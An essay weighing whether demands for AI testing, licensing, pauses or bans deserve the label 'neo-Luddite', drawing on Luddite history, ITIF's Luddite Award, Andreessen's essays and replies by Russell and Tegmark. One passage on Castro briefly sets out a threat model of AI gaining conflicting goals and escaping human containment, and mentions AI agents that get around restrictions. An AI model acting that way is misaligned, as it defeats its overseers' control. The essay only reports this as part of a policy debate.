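# Whether Demands for AI Safety and Reliability Can Fairly Be Called Neo-Luddite

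## Luddites, neo-Luddites and the demands made of AI

A neo-Luddite is a person who opposes much of modern technology and the idea of progress behind it. A loose movement adopted the name around 1990. Far more often, the word is an insult for anyone who seems to resist a new machine, and critics now apply it to people who want governments and companies to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, restrict them or stop building them. Andrew Maynard, writing in The Conversation, observed that people also apply the label to entrepreneurs who argue for a more measured pace of innovation and to teenagers who have given up smartphones for flip phones. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were jointly nominated for a "Luddite Award" in 2015 after warning about AI.

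Whether the term "neo-Luddite" fits depends partly on history, because the term relies on what people believe the first Luddites did. It also depends on what self-declared neo-Luddites stand for and on exactly what the person being called one has asked for.

### The machine-breakers of 1811 to 1817

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) dates their activity from March 1811 to April 1817. They had served long apprenticeships, and many worked at home or in small shops. The writer Brian Merchant explains in NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that these workers decided for themselves how to run their working day.

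Luddism began in the stocking trade around Nottingham. The framework knitters who worked in it were already machine operators, in a trade that had used knitting frames for some two centuries. They were angry about a change in how employers used the frames. Some hosiers had turned to wide frames, which produced broad sheets of material that were cut up and sewn into cheap, shoddy stockings, whereas a proper stocking was knitted in one piece. Hosiers were also hiring "colts", workers who had not completed the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. In February 1811 knitters at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, broke into workshops and took the jack-wires, without which a frame cannot run. According to Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches, to be returned when the employers met their terms on pay, apprentices and quality. The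 employers did not, and on 11 March a crowd smashed about 60 frames in a night.

The knitters' choice of targets is the best evidence of what they objected to. On 10 November 1811 a group forced its way into the house of a hosier at Bulwell, losing one man to gunfire. They destroyed all the wide frames and left the standard ones alone. The knitters listed their targets in a declaration of 1 January 1812, signed from "Ned Lud's Office" in Sherwood Forest and now in the Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*. They promised to break frames that made "spurious articles", frames whose owners paid less than the prices settled in 1809 and 1810, silk frames "not marking the work according to quality", and any frame whose operator was not paid in coin. They claimed legal authority for this from a charter of Charles II that let them destroy machines making fraudulent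 goods.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered through dozens of villages could hardly sustain a strike, but breaking frames guaranteed a stoppage. Hobsbawm held that the Midlands attacks were not directed against new machinery, which slightly overstates the case, because Griffin describes the wide frames as new and the knitters plainly singled them out. Nor does his claim apply to Yorkshire, where croppers trimmed the nap of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds and attacked the shearing frames that did the same job with less skill. In Lancashire the main targets were steam-powered looms, and the crowds were often rioting over food as well. The popular correction that the Luddites had nothing against technology therefore holds for Nottingham but is only partly true of Huddersfield.

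The Luddites could also be brutal. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a notice of December 1811 that threatens informers with death. In April 1812, soldiers and guards beat off an attack on Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, and two Luddites died. Later that month, a group of croppers murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

People who use "Luddite" as an insult tend to forget that a lawful campaign ran alongside the machine-breaking. The knitters' committee lobbied Parliament for more than five months for a bill that would have regulated pay and prohibited certain poor-quality goods. The House of Lords rejected it in one afternoon, on 24 July 1812, in a debate recorded in Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012). The Earl of Lauderdale thought it monstrous to ban an article that customers wanted on the ground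 that it was not a good one. The Earl of Liverpool granted that the bill's promoters meant well, but said that commerce prospers the less lawmakers meddle with it, and that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery.

So the knitters wanted, in part, a product standard, but they were also protecting their own interests. The standard would have supported their wages, and their other demands would have kept out cheaper competitors, many of them women and workers without apprenticeships. By late 1811, some knitters were also smashing standard knitting frames because women operated them.

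The government responded with troops and then with the death penalty. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* record for 14 February 1812, it had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham within four weeks, more than any local disturbance had ever needed. Hobsbawm puts the eventual deployment at 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. The minister told the Commons that rioters had broken nearly 1,000 frames, and asked it to raise the penalty from fourteen years' transportation (removal to a penal colony) to death. He traced the riots to disputes between masters and workmen after a boom in trade with South America had collapsed, and did not accuse the rioters of hating machines.

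The poet Lord Byron opposed the measure in the Lords. In the speech, as printed in History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech*, he mocked the idea that unemployed men, "in the blindness of their ignorance", had failed to rejoice at improvements so beneficial to mankind. Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act* still became law on 20 March 1812, for two years. Hansard records that by December 1813 the Commons was debating a replacement bill that made the penalty transportation for life. After a special court sat at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men.

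Repression was only one reason the movement faded. Binfield lists others: food became cheaper, some employers gave way on wages and the use of machines, and the government lifted wartime restrictions that had closed foreign markets to British cloth. Binfield takes this as a sign that machinery alone had never been the main grievance. The inference is fair, since the riots stopped even though the machines stayed, but soldiers and hangings would also have deterred some people who did hate machines.

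### How the name became an insult

Ned Lud supposedly smashed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779, and the rioters turned him into a captain, a general and a king. For well over a century afterwards, "Luddite" was an uncommon word that meant only these rioters. It gained a wider sense after the Second World War. In 1947 a writer in a Texas newspaper disclaimed "a Luddite attitude" to atomic energy. The encyclopedia article *Luddites and Luddism* credits this change mainly to the novelist C. P. Snow, whose 1959 lecture on "the two cultures" called literary intellectuals natural Luddites. After Snow, the word became a standard way to dismiss critics of science as uninformed.

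The word then became more popular as computers spread. The technology site Motherboard cites Google's counts of words in printed books, which show "Luddite" becoming more common from the 1960s. It also cites "A Neo-Luddite Interpretation", a 1978 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that argued against expanding military research. So "neo-Luddite" could describe a call to restrain one line of research twelve years before anyone wrote a manifesto under that name.

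Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* describes today's insult as ranging from laughable ineptitude with gadgets to stubborn opposition to any change. Jones's *Against Technology* traces how a collective movement of workers came to stand for an individual's conviction against technology. In the process, the word lost its connection to bargaining over pay, training and quality. Binfield concludes that every use of the word outside its historical setting is a mistake, whether as praise or as abuse. This is hopeless as a rule for English usage, because word meanings change, but it is a sound warning about argument. Someone who calls an AI critic a Luddite in the modern sense cannot cite the events of 1812 as proof that such critics are foolish, because the men of 1812 were mostly not Luddites in that sense.

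### Neo-Luddism as its adherents defined it

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, tried to give the scattered critics of modern technology a common platform in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990). She had recently finished a book about people made ill by asbestos, pesticides, radiation or contraceptive devices, and she saw them as heirs of the Luddites because they too were victims of progress they had not chosen.

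Her first principle begins, "Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology." Technology, she writes, is part of human creativity. She and her allies oppose the kinds that destroy lives and communities, and also those that come from a worldview in which reason, possessions and technical development are the keys to human fulfilment. Her second principle is that all technologies are political. In her view, makers build their own interests into a machine's structure, so it is not a neutral tool that is good or bad depending on its user. On this view, television gives corporations a market and a means of shaping opinion, whatever programmes it shows. Her third principle is that convenience to the individual is a poor guide to judging a technology, and that one has to ask what a society loses by it and who bears the loss.

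Then comes the programme. Glendinning favours "the dismantling" of six classes of technology:

- nuclear technologies
- chemical technologies, meaning those that create synthetic and often poisonous substances
- genetic engineering
- television
- electromagnetic technologies, whose radiation she blames for stress and disease
- computers, which in her account sicken the people who make them, strengthen central power and remove people from direct experience of life

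In their place she wants community-controlled solar, wind and water power, organic farming and medicine, and tools that their users can understand and have helped design.

On her own definitions, this is not a contradiction. She borrows from the critic Lewis Mumford the idea that a technology includes the skills and social organisation around a machine, so a village windmill counts as technology, and she supports it. Her claim to be "not anti-technology" is true if it means that she is not hostile to tools as such. But it does not answer a critic who uses "neo-Luddite" to mean a person who would do away with most of what the twentieth century invented. Carrying out her list literally would leave very little of a modern hospital. A disclaimer like hers has to be judged by the programme that follows it, and the same is true of similar disclaimers in the AI debate.

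Glendinning also writes that regulating or eliminating individual items, such as pesticides or nuclear weapons, will not be enough, and that the remedy is a new worldview. In *The Neo-Luddites*, Kirkpatrick Sale, the movement's best-known chronicler, reports a similar argument by the activist Jerry Mander, who held that nobody can have a "good" nuclear power plant, even with saints in charge, because danger and centralised control are inherent in it. If Mander is right, no safety test can clear such a plant, because the fault lies in the kind of machine it is. A person who asks for a test assumes that some version could pass. Neo-Luddites therefore differ from ordinary safety advocates in kind, not just in how cautious they are.

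Sale himself draws the circle much wider. He describes a spectrum that begins with victims' associations (he counts about three dozen national ones in the United States, including groups for asbestos and for the Dalkon Shield contraceptive) and takes in campaigns against toxic waste, French farmers blocking roads over a trade agreement, and Indian villagers resisting dams. It extends to Earth First!, an environmental group whose members drove spikes into trees and disabled bulldozers, and which by one estimate of 1990 was costing industry $20 million to $30 million a year. At the far end stand several dozen intellectuals who accept the name outright. Among those who have said "I am a Luddite", Sale includes Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called for "a moratorium on progress". (Some present-day critics of AI claim the name too.)

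This definition is too wide to be much use. If an asbestos victim who wants compensation is a neo-Luddite, then so is nearly everyone who has ever complained about a dangerous product, and the word no longer distinguishes someone who would dismantle computers from someone who wants a warning printed on the box. Sale also quotes a narrower account from the economist Charles Cobb, who wrote that the original Luddites dealt with the particular effects of particular machines, while neo-Luddites worry about how dependence on technology changes the character of a whole society. Someone who asks for evidence that one AI system works before a hospital buys it is, on Cobb's account, closer to the original Luddites than to Glendinning.

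Many people also associate neo-Luddism with the violence of Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber who killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against modern technology. But a neo-Luddite congress in Ohio in 1996 committed itself to passive resistance, and Cobb had already said the movement did not propose to smash machines.

### Fear of technology and the ladder of demands

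Technophobia is an irrational fear or dislike of technology. Without "irrational", the word would also cover reasonable caution around dangerous machines. Psychologists have measured technophobia in individuals by questionnaire. Michelle Weil and Larry Rosen surveyed 3,392 first-year university students in 23 countries between 1992 and 1994 and classed 58% of those in Japan as highly technophobic, compared with fewer than 30% in the United States. Japan did not reject electronics, so unease about using computers is evidently different from opposition to them. A reasoned objection to one technology differs from both, even when the person making it is also afraid.

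A safety demand is any call for measures meant to prevent harm from AI. These demands differ greatly in how much they would withhold from the public, so it is useful to rank them on that basis.

| Demand | What it would require | What happens to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer tries the system on set tasks, and tries to make it misbehave, before release | Release follows, perhaps after repairs |
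| Outside audit | People whom the developer does not control check the system or the developer's own tests | Usually the same, with some delay |
| Incident reporting | The company tells a regulator or the public when the system causes harm or nearly does | It stays in use |
| Licensing | The developer needs official permission to build or sell certain systems | It waits until the developer has made its case |
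| Pause | Developers stop a defined kind of work for a set time or until they meet a condition | Work stops, with resumption in view |
| Ban | The law forbids a kind of system or a use of it | It has no lawful future unless the law changes |

The biggest step up the ladder is to licensing, which moves the burden of proof from the person who fears harm to the person who wants to build. But a ban on one narrow use, such as weapons that choose their own human targets, might withhold less from the public than a licence that every chatbot maker had to obtain, even though a ban is higher on the ladder. How strict a licence is also depends on the standard and on who applies it.

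Some of these demands concern reliability, which people often confuse with safety. A car that fails to start every other morning is unreliable, but the failure endangers nobody. A reliable car can still be unsafe if it catches fire when hit from behind. Brakes that fail one time in ten are unsafe because they are unreliable. The same distinctions apply to AI systems. A program that garbles every twentieth word of a meeting transcript is a nuisance, but the same error rate in a doctor's dictated prescriptions could kill a patient. A program that always gave correct instructions for making a poison would be dangerous because it was reliable.

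A reliability requirement is a demand that someone show, before people depend on a system, that it does its task correctly at a stated rate under stated conditions. Buyers ask this of scales and lifts without any theory of catastrophe. In the AI debate, this demand most resembles the knitters' complaint about bad stockings.

### Four things the label may assert

"Neo-Luddite" can make at least four separate accusations, and people who use it seldom specify which one they intend.

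Calling someone a neo-Luddite may mean that the person has an irrational fear. Evidence for this would be a belief that does not change when the facts do, or a dread of any new device. The demand alone does not show whether someone has such a fear, since calm people can ask for foolish bans, and fear sometimes leads people to ask for sensible tests. A mistaken prediction does not show a phobia either, because people get the future wrong for many reasons.

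Calling someone a neo-Luddite may mean that the person rejects modern technology in general. To show this, a critic has to look beyond AI to what the person has argued about vaccines, nuclear power or genetic engineering. Glendinning's list is a convenient standard. Personal habits are weak evidence either way. For example, Sale mentions an editor, John Davis, who tended to think technology was inherently evil even though he used email and a laser printer to spread that view.

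A third accusation is that the rules these people want would hold back progress. This doesn't depend on what they feel or believe, so it could be true even of an engineer who loves computers. It should be judged by how similar rules have worked in practice, including what they delayed or made more expensive and what harm they prevented.

Finally, the literal sense is machine-breaking as a tactic, and the evidence for it is sabotage or threats of sabotage. Writing to a legislator does not qualify, although one movement can both petition legislators and break machines, as in 1812.

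The original Luddites were clearly guilty only of the last accusation. The third is arguable, at least against the croppers, and the first two fit the Luddites poorly. Proving one accusation does not prove the others, and calling for a licensing law is not in itself evidence for any of them, except perhaps the third.

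## The case that the label is fair

The most careful case for calling AI's critics Luddites comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington, DC, think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation. In 2014 ITIF began giving an annual Luddite Award to whoever it thought had done most that year to obstruct new technology. The award was a joke, but there was an argument behind it that does not depend on anyone being afraid of machines.

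### The Luddite Award

In December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees and asked the public to pick a winner. One entry was "alarmists" who spoke of an AI apocalypse, including "respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". Another was the campaign to ban "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Hawking appeared in both. Most of the other entries had little to do with AI, including Ohio and other states that had banned red light cameras, a paper industry that opposed electronic labelling, and the Center for Food Safety, which was fighting genetically modified food. After a month of voting, the AI "alarmists" won the award with 27% of the vote.

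Silicon UK recalled remarks by the best-known of them. Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that a thinking machine could redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", and Bill Gates said he was concerned and agreed with Musk. None of the three demanded a ban in these remarks. Gizmodo, which objected to the nominations, pointed out that the open letter behind ITIF's complaint had asked for responsible oversight so that society would benefit from AI. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons were a separate entry and lost. ITIF was therefore applying the label even to people who fell short of the mildest demands, mainly because they had expressed alarm.

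ITIF had applied the label just as freely the year before. The first award, in 2014, went to states that had stopped Tesla from opening stores to sell cars directly to the public, according to ITIF. Musk, whose company those states had blocked, shared the 2015 award. The 2014 nominees also included the National Rifle Association, for opposing "smart guns", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, for opposing health information technology. In ITIF's view, each nominee stood in the way of an innovation, even if it had no fear of the technology itself, as with the National Rifle Association and guns or the states and cars. When ITIF announced the 2015 list, its president, Robert Atkinson, attributed such obstruction to "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology" and did not mention phobia.

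### Atkinson's argument about effects

ITIF (2015) gives the economic premise in its report on the nominees, published the same day. It argues that all households can earn high incomes only if living standards rise quickly, that this takes new technology, and that a society unwilling to take risks will stagnate. In ITIF's account, neo-Luddites have traded their sledgehammers for "something much more powerful: bad ideas". ITIF says they persuade policymakers and the public that innovation causes social problems, when in fact it solves them.

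Accounts of the award often leave out what Atkinson said about Musk and Hawking when ITIF announced the result: "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including research to make AI safe. But he accused them of having "given aid and comfort" to a spreading neo-Luddite impulse, a serious charge in words taken from the US Constitution's definition of treason. He argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, which is likely to erode support for AI research, development and adoption. In a passage of the nominee report that Gizmodo quotes, he added that the campaign against AI could "dry up funding" for everything except work on controlling it.

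This charge is about effects, not motives, so Atkinson did not need to show what anyone felt or believed. A doctor who overstates a vaccine's side effects in good faith can lower the vaccination rate as much as a crank can, even if she vaccinates her own children. Likewise, Musk's enthusiasm for rockets and electric cars is irrelevant if his talk of "summoning the demon" leads a senator to vote against a research budget.

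Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Living standards rise chiefly through new technology, and new technology needs a society that tolerates risk.
2. AI promises especially large benefits, and how soon they arrive depends on investment and on people's willingness to use it.
3. Prominent warnings of catastrophe frighten the public and policymakers, whatever the speaker intends.
4. Frightened people support less AI research, development and adoption.
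5. The catastrophe is too distant or too unlikely to justify that loss.
6. Anyone who slows a beneficial technology without good reason helps the neo-Luddite cause, even if they love technology.

Therefore, people who issue such warnings about AI help the neo-Luddite cause.

Atkinson supported the claim that catastrophe is distant by forecasting that fully autonomous AI, if it ever came, was "more like a century than a decade" away. His argument also depends on a rule he did not spell out, that slowing a beneficial technology amounts to helping neo-Luddites. Without that rule, it shows only that alarm does harm. Even with the rule, ITIF can conclude only that Musk helped neo-Luddites, whereas the name of the prize implies that he is one.

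ITIF did not always avoid claims about motives. According to its nominee report, neo-Luddites "seek a world that is largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". AI researchers quickly protested that Atkinson had misread their altruism as paranoia, in a reply excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). His later statement about Musk and Hawking makes a stronger case for the label because it requires much less proof of anyone's motives.

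### The charge of technophobia

A cruder accusation is that people ask for AI safety because new technology scares them. The main source for it is Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. He found "hysterical fear and paranoia" in the public conversation about AI and called it a moral panic, by which he meant a social contagion that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world or society. He wrote that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each caused a similar panic. The essay's text does not use the word "Luddite", but a passage on fears of mass unemployment links to an encyclopedia article about the Luddites.

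The full charge has four steps:

1. Every important new technology has set off a panic that exaggerated the danger.
2. The alarm about AI resembles those panics: it spreads by contagion, it makes extreme predictions, and it offers no test that could prove it wrong.
3. The alarm about AI is therefore an expression of irrational fear.
4. Policymakers should give no weight to demands that arise from irrational fear.

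Therefore, policymakers should give no weight to demands for AI safety.

Andreessen argues for everything here except the rule about policymakers. He asks believers in an AI catastrophe for a testable hypothesis and what would falsify it, and says they usually answer only that he can't prove it won't happen. He traces the fear of our own creations back to the Greek myth of Prometheus and to *Frankenstein*. He then questions his opponents' motives, which he says he would normally avoid doing. He suggests that those who build AI while warning about it are claiming credit for the importance of their work. He also says that professional safety researchers have salaries that depend on alarm, and that "AI risk" has become a cult, in the tradition of movements that expect an apocalypse followed by a purified world.

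But he also grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about. He writes that impugning motives is not sufficient and that the arguments must be answered on their merits. He calls the idea of AI deciding to kill people a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. Only after making this argument does he turn to motives, and he uses the talk of cults to explain why intelligent people believe something he thinks he has already shown to be false. People who repeat the cult accusation without the argument leave out his reason for thinking the belief is false.

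### The cost of delay, and who gains from rules

Andreessen has two further arguments that, like Atkinson's, concern effects, and both are better than the one about panic.

The first is about lives. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He cites nuclear power as a precedent and blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a possible danger justifies restraint before anyone has proved it. He says the principle stopped the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and he ranks this halt among the worst mistakes Western society has made in his lifetime. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the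 value it produces. If that holds for AI, the public would bear nearly all of the loss from a delay, and investors like Andreessen would bear a small share.

Suppose AI would save 100,000 lives a year once it was in general use, and a licensing law delayed it by one year. The delay would lead to 100,000 more deaths. But with about 8 billion people alive, the law would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 80,000. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible numbers, the argument from lives lost works only if the chance of catastrophe, or the effect of the law on that chance, is close to zero. Andreessen believes that it is, though he would presumably refuse to do the calculation, since he regards the danger as untestable.

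The other argument is about who gains from regulation. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition in the United States in the 1920s. Baptists campaigned for it because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited because the law removed their legal competitors. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who truly fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can copy and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress sold to the public as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but which he says left them much larger.

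The strength of this argument is that it can hold even if the worriers are honest and right about the danger. Andreessen writes that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", and he can make the argument without calling anyone a technophobe. But it applies far more to some demands than to others. A licence requirement can keep a small competitor out of the market altogether, and the cost of applying is a greater burden for a firm with ten employees than for one with ten thousand. A duty to report accidents does much less to protect an incumbent.

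Andreessen also has a reason to resist mild rules. He says in his experience with social media, any system for restricting even the worst content led to demands for more censorship, and he expects the same with AI. "The slippery slope is not a fallacy", he writes. Gordon (2023) noted in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* that Andreessen cited no specific case of censorship going too far in AI. The argument is also about controls on what AI systems may say, so it would need separate support to apply to, for example, a test of whether a medical system misreads scans.

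His own programme includes bans on particular uses of AI. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and wants police and security agencies to use AI against them. He says existing laws already cover most of the harm, and the government should ban any new harmful use that someone identifies. But he rejects rules on development, even ones much weaker than a ban, because he thinks developers should build as fast as they can and the law should deal with people who misuse the result.

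The manifesto is blunter than the first essay. It describes economic growth as continuing "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites", and lists the names of what Andreessen considers a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology. The list includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management", which is routine at banks and airlines. He insists, much as ITIF did, that the enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but he attributes resentment, bitterness and rage to the people who hold those ideas. Charges about effects and charges about motives tend to appear together, and a reader has to separate them.

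### The accusation in 2025 and 2026

ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) still uses the word, describing "today's neo-Luddite, anti-corporate activists" as people whose goal is to slow AI, if not stop it. The article is about wages and jobs, and disputes the popular view that British workers waited half a century to gain from industrialisation. Part of its argument is that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, so there was little extra output for anyone to capture. The author disclaims free-market libertarianism and is happy for the state to play a key role in development, so the objection is to slowing technology, not to government as such.

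This accusation differs from the one Atkinson made in 2015. Its targets are now critics of capitalism instead of celebrated technologists, and the charge is about their aims. That makes it easier to prove against people who openly want AI to stop, but it does not apply to those who want AI to succeed and ask for it to be tested first.

The article criticizes James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, for sounding too gloomy about AI and wages. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) himself later attributed calls for a permanent ban on "superintelligence" to an "aversion to the risk and disruption" that come with a dynamic market economy. He found people with this aversion across the political spectrum and considered their demand for a ban inevitable. Aversion to risk is a milder diagnosis than hysteria, and it is not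 obviously irrational, since it also leads people to buy insurance.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, has meanwhile updated the argument about effects. Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), by Daniel Castro, answers an Anthropic scientist who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Castro replies that no historical record or empirical model can support such a number. Extinction would require a chain of events: AI becomes vastly more capable, it acquires goals that conflict with human interests, it gains autonomy and resources, people fail to detect or contain it, and it overcomes every remaining obstacle. Researchers have demonstrated pieces of this in controlled settings, he says, but there is little evidence that the whole sequence will happen. (A long chain lowers a probability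 without necessarily making it negligible. Five steps that each had an even chance, given the ones before, would together come to about 3%.)

Castro adds a point that Atkinson did not make in 2015. More capable AI could help researchers find security flaws, test safeguards and study how AI systems work, so slowing AI down might also slow down the work that makes it safe. If so, a pause could fail to provide the safety its supporters want.

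Castro no longer argues that catastrophe is far away, though, only that nobody can show it to be likely. Atkinson thought it premature to worry because full autonomy was probably a century off. Eleven years later, Castro describes AI agents that find ways around restrictions, and models so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that he says a national defence effort is urgently needed. He still points to the limits of driverless cars and household robots, but says that these do not show superintelligence to be impossible or distant.

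Castro no longer objects to the milder demands. He says the real risks of AI warrant serious investment in testing, monitoring and accountability. In November, in Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), he backed "sensible safeguards", more federal money for safety research and support for the government's AI standards centre. He counted pauses in AI development, moratoriums on building data centres and very broad regulation among the measures that could constrain American AI companies and limit the technology's economic benefits. In this version of the case, the label applies mostly to demands from about licensing upward.

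In January 2026, Andreessen's firm, a16z, reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the first essay. In it, he argues that open markets should shape AI's future instead of regulation, and that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. The firm evidently still wants people to hear the argument, but the reissue is weak evidence of what Andreessen himself thinks three years later.

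### Which premises are facts and which are values

Much of Atkinson's argument consists of factual claims. Surveys and spending records could help settle whether warnings reduce research budgets or put off customers, though not easily. Gizmodo replied in 2015 that companies and governments were already spending billions on AI. This does not refute Atkinson's premise, which is that they would have spent more if nobody had raised the alarm, but he did not measure the difference when he announced the award. The size and distance of the danger are also factual questions, but they concern the future, and experts disagree about them.

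How much danger to accept for the sake of faster growth is a question of value. Two people could agree that a regulation would delay new medicines by a year and avert a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and still disagree about whether to pass it. Andreessen also makes a value judgment when he describes preventable deaths as murder, because he treats failing to save someone as equivalent to killing them. Saying that whoever slows a beneficial technology helps neo-Luddites is a decision about how to use a word, rather than a fact or a value. Someone could accept everything Atkinson says about funding and still prefer to call Musk mistaken.

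The technophobia charge depends on a different kind of fact, which is why particular people believe what they do about AI. Past panics can make fear a more likely explanation, but they can't show that it explains a given person's views. The critic must also assume that demands rooted in fear deserve no weight, a principle about how to treat other people's arguments that Andreessen himself stops short of endorsing.

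The argument about Baptists and bootleggers succeeds only if a proposed rule would burden newcomers more than established firms and the lost competition would do more damage than the rule prevents. It does not depend on anyone's sincerity. The evidence would come from the text of the rule and the cost of complying with it, so the conclusion could differ from bill to bill.

The charge about effects also requires different proof for different demands. Nobody disputes that a pause would delay AI, since delay is its purpose, so the critic has to show that the danger is small or that a pause would be useless against it. If the demand is for a test that takes three weeks, the critic has to show that a three-week delay matters or that the test will grow into something longer.

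## The reply that safety advocates favour technology

People accused of technophobia can answer by pointing to technology they have built, paid for or praised. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark did so on 24 December 2015, soon after ITIF announced its nominees for the Luddite Award. They replied on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was the institute's president. Most of their evidence concerned a few famous people and the signatories of two open letters. Researchers have since surveyed tens of thousands of people about AI, and some of those surveys test the accusation much more directly.

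### Russell and Tegmark's answer to ITIF

ITIF had called the people promoting safety research Luddites and "AI detractors". Russell and Tegmark found this bizarre, because thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the same aims in two open letters, one supporting beneficial AI and the other opposing offensive autonomous weapons. They also pointed out that Musk had landed a rocket only days earlier. They argued that ITIF's reasoning would make Luddites of Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of computer science and control theory, because both had warned that machines more capable than humans could cause problems for humanity, and that the word would then have "lost its meaning".

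The signatures are the strongest part of this reply. People who dread a technology seldom spend their careers building it, so technophobia is unlikely to explain why thousands of AI's builders have asked for safety research.

The appeal to Turing and Wiener is weaker. Both men had been dead for decades by 2015, and neither had endorsed any of the measures ITIF was arguing about that year. Their example shows that someone can worry about superhuman machines without disliking machines, but the worry could still be mistaken, since brilliant people are often wrong about the future.

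The reply also did not settle Atkinson's main complaint. A few weeks later he conceded that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, but he still objected to the effects of their alarm. Russell and Tegmark made two arguments about effects. The first was that investment in AI was higher than ever and included a billion dollars for OpenAI, a large share of it from Musk. Like Gizmodo's point about spending, this does not refute Atkinson's premise. Their much better argument was that failures of control could slow AI research by damaging public confidence. They cited the "Flash Crash", a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading played a part. They wrote that the goal of safety work was to ensure that AI research continued, not to slow it down. Anyone who believes this and wants AI to advance has a reason to ask for tests.

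They also defended the proposed ban on offensive autonomous weapons, arguing that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons and that both sciences had flourished afterwards. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that wanting to outlaw one use of a science means being hostile to the science. It is less useful to someone who wants to stop a whole line of AI research, because the weapons treaties did not restrict ordinary biology and chemistry.

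Russell made a related argument the following year with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had complained that predictions of doom often neglect AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell compared his complaint to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity. They named other eminent people who were worried, and also cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad on balance or catastrophic for humanity. A survey of the field, even one that many people didn't answer, is better evidence than a list of eminent names, because nobody picked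 the respondents for their opinions.

### Advocates who now want AI to slow down

The 2015 statement of aims no longer covers everyone who makes safety demands. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's own organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). Others have since called for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Supporters of a pause or a ban cannot answer critics by quoting the 2015 assurance that nobody wanted to slow AI research.

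But someone who asks for a pause has not necessarily turned against technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, set out around 2000 to build a superhuman AI himself. He and Bostrom came out of transhumanism, a movement to lengthen life and extend human abilities through technology. Bostrom wrote, in a line that Dafoe and Russell quote, that success in controlling AI would lead to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". Glendinning, by contrast, wanted to dismantle computers. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed speeding up some technologies, particularly those that help people defend themselves, while taking more care with superintelligent AI.

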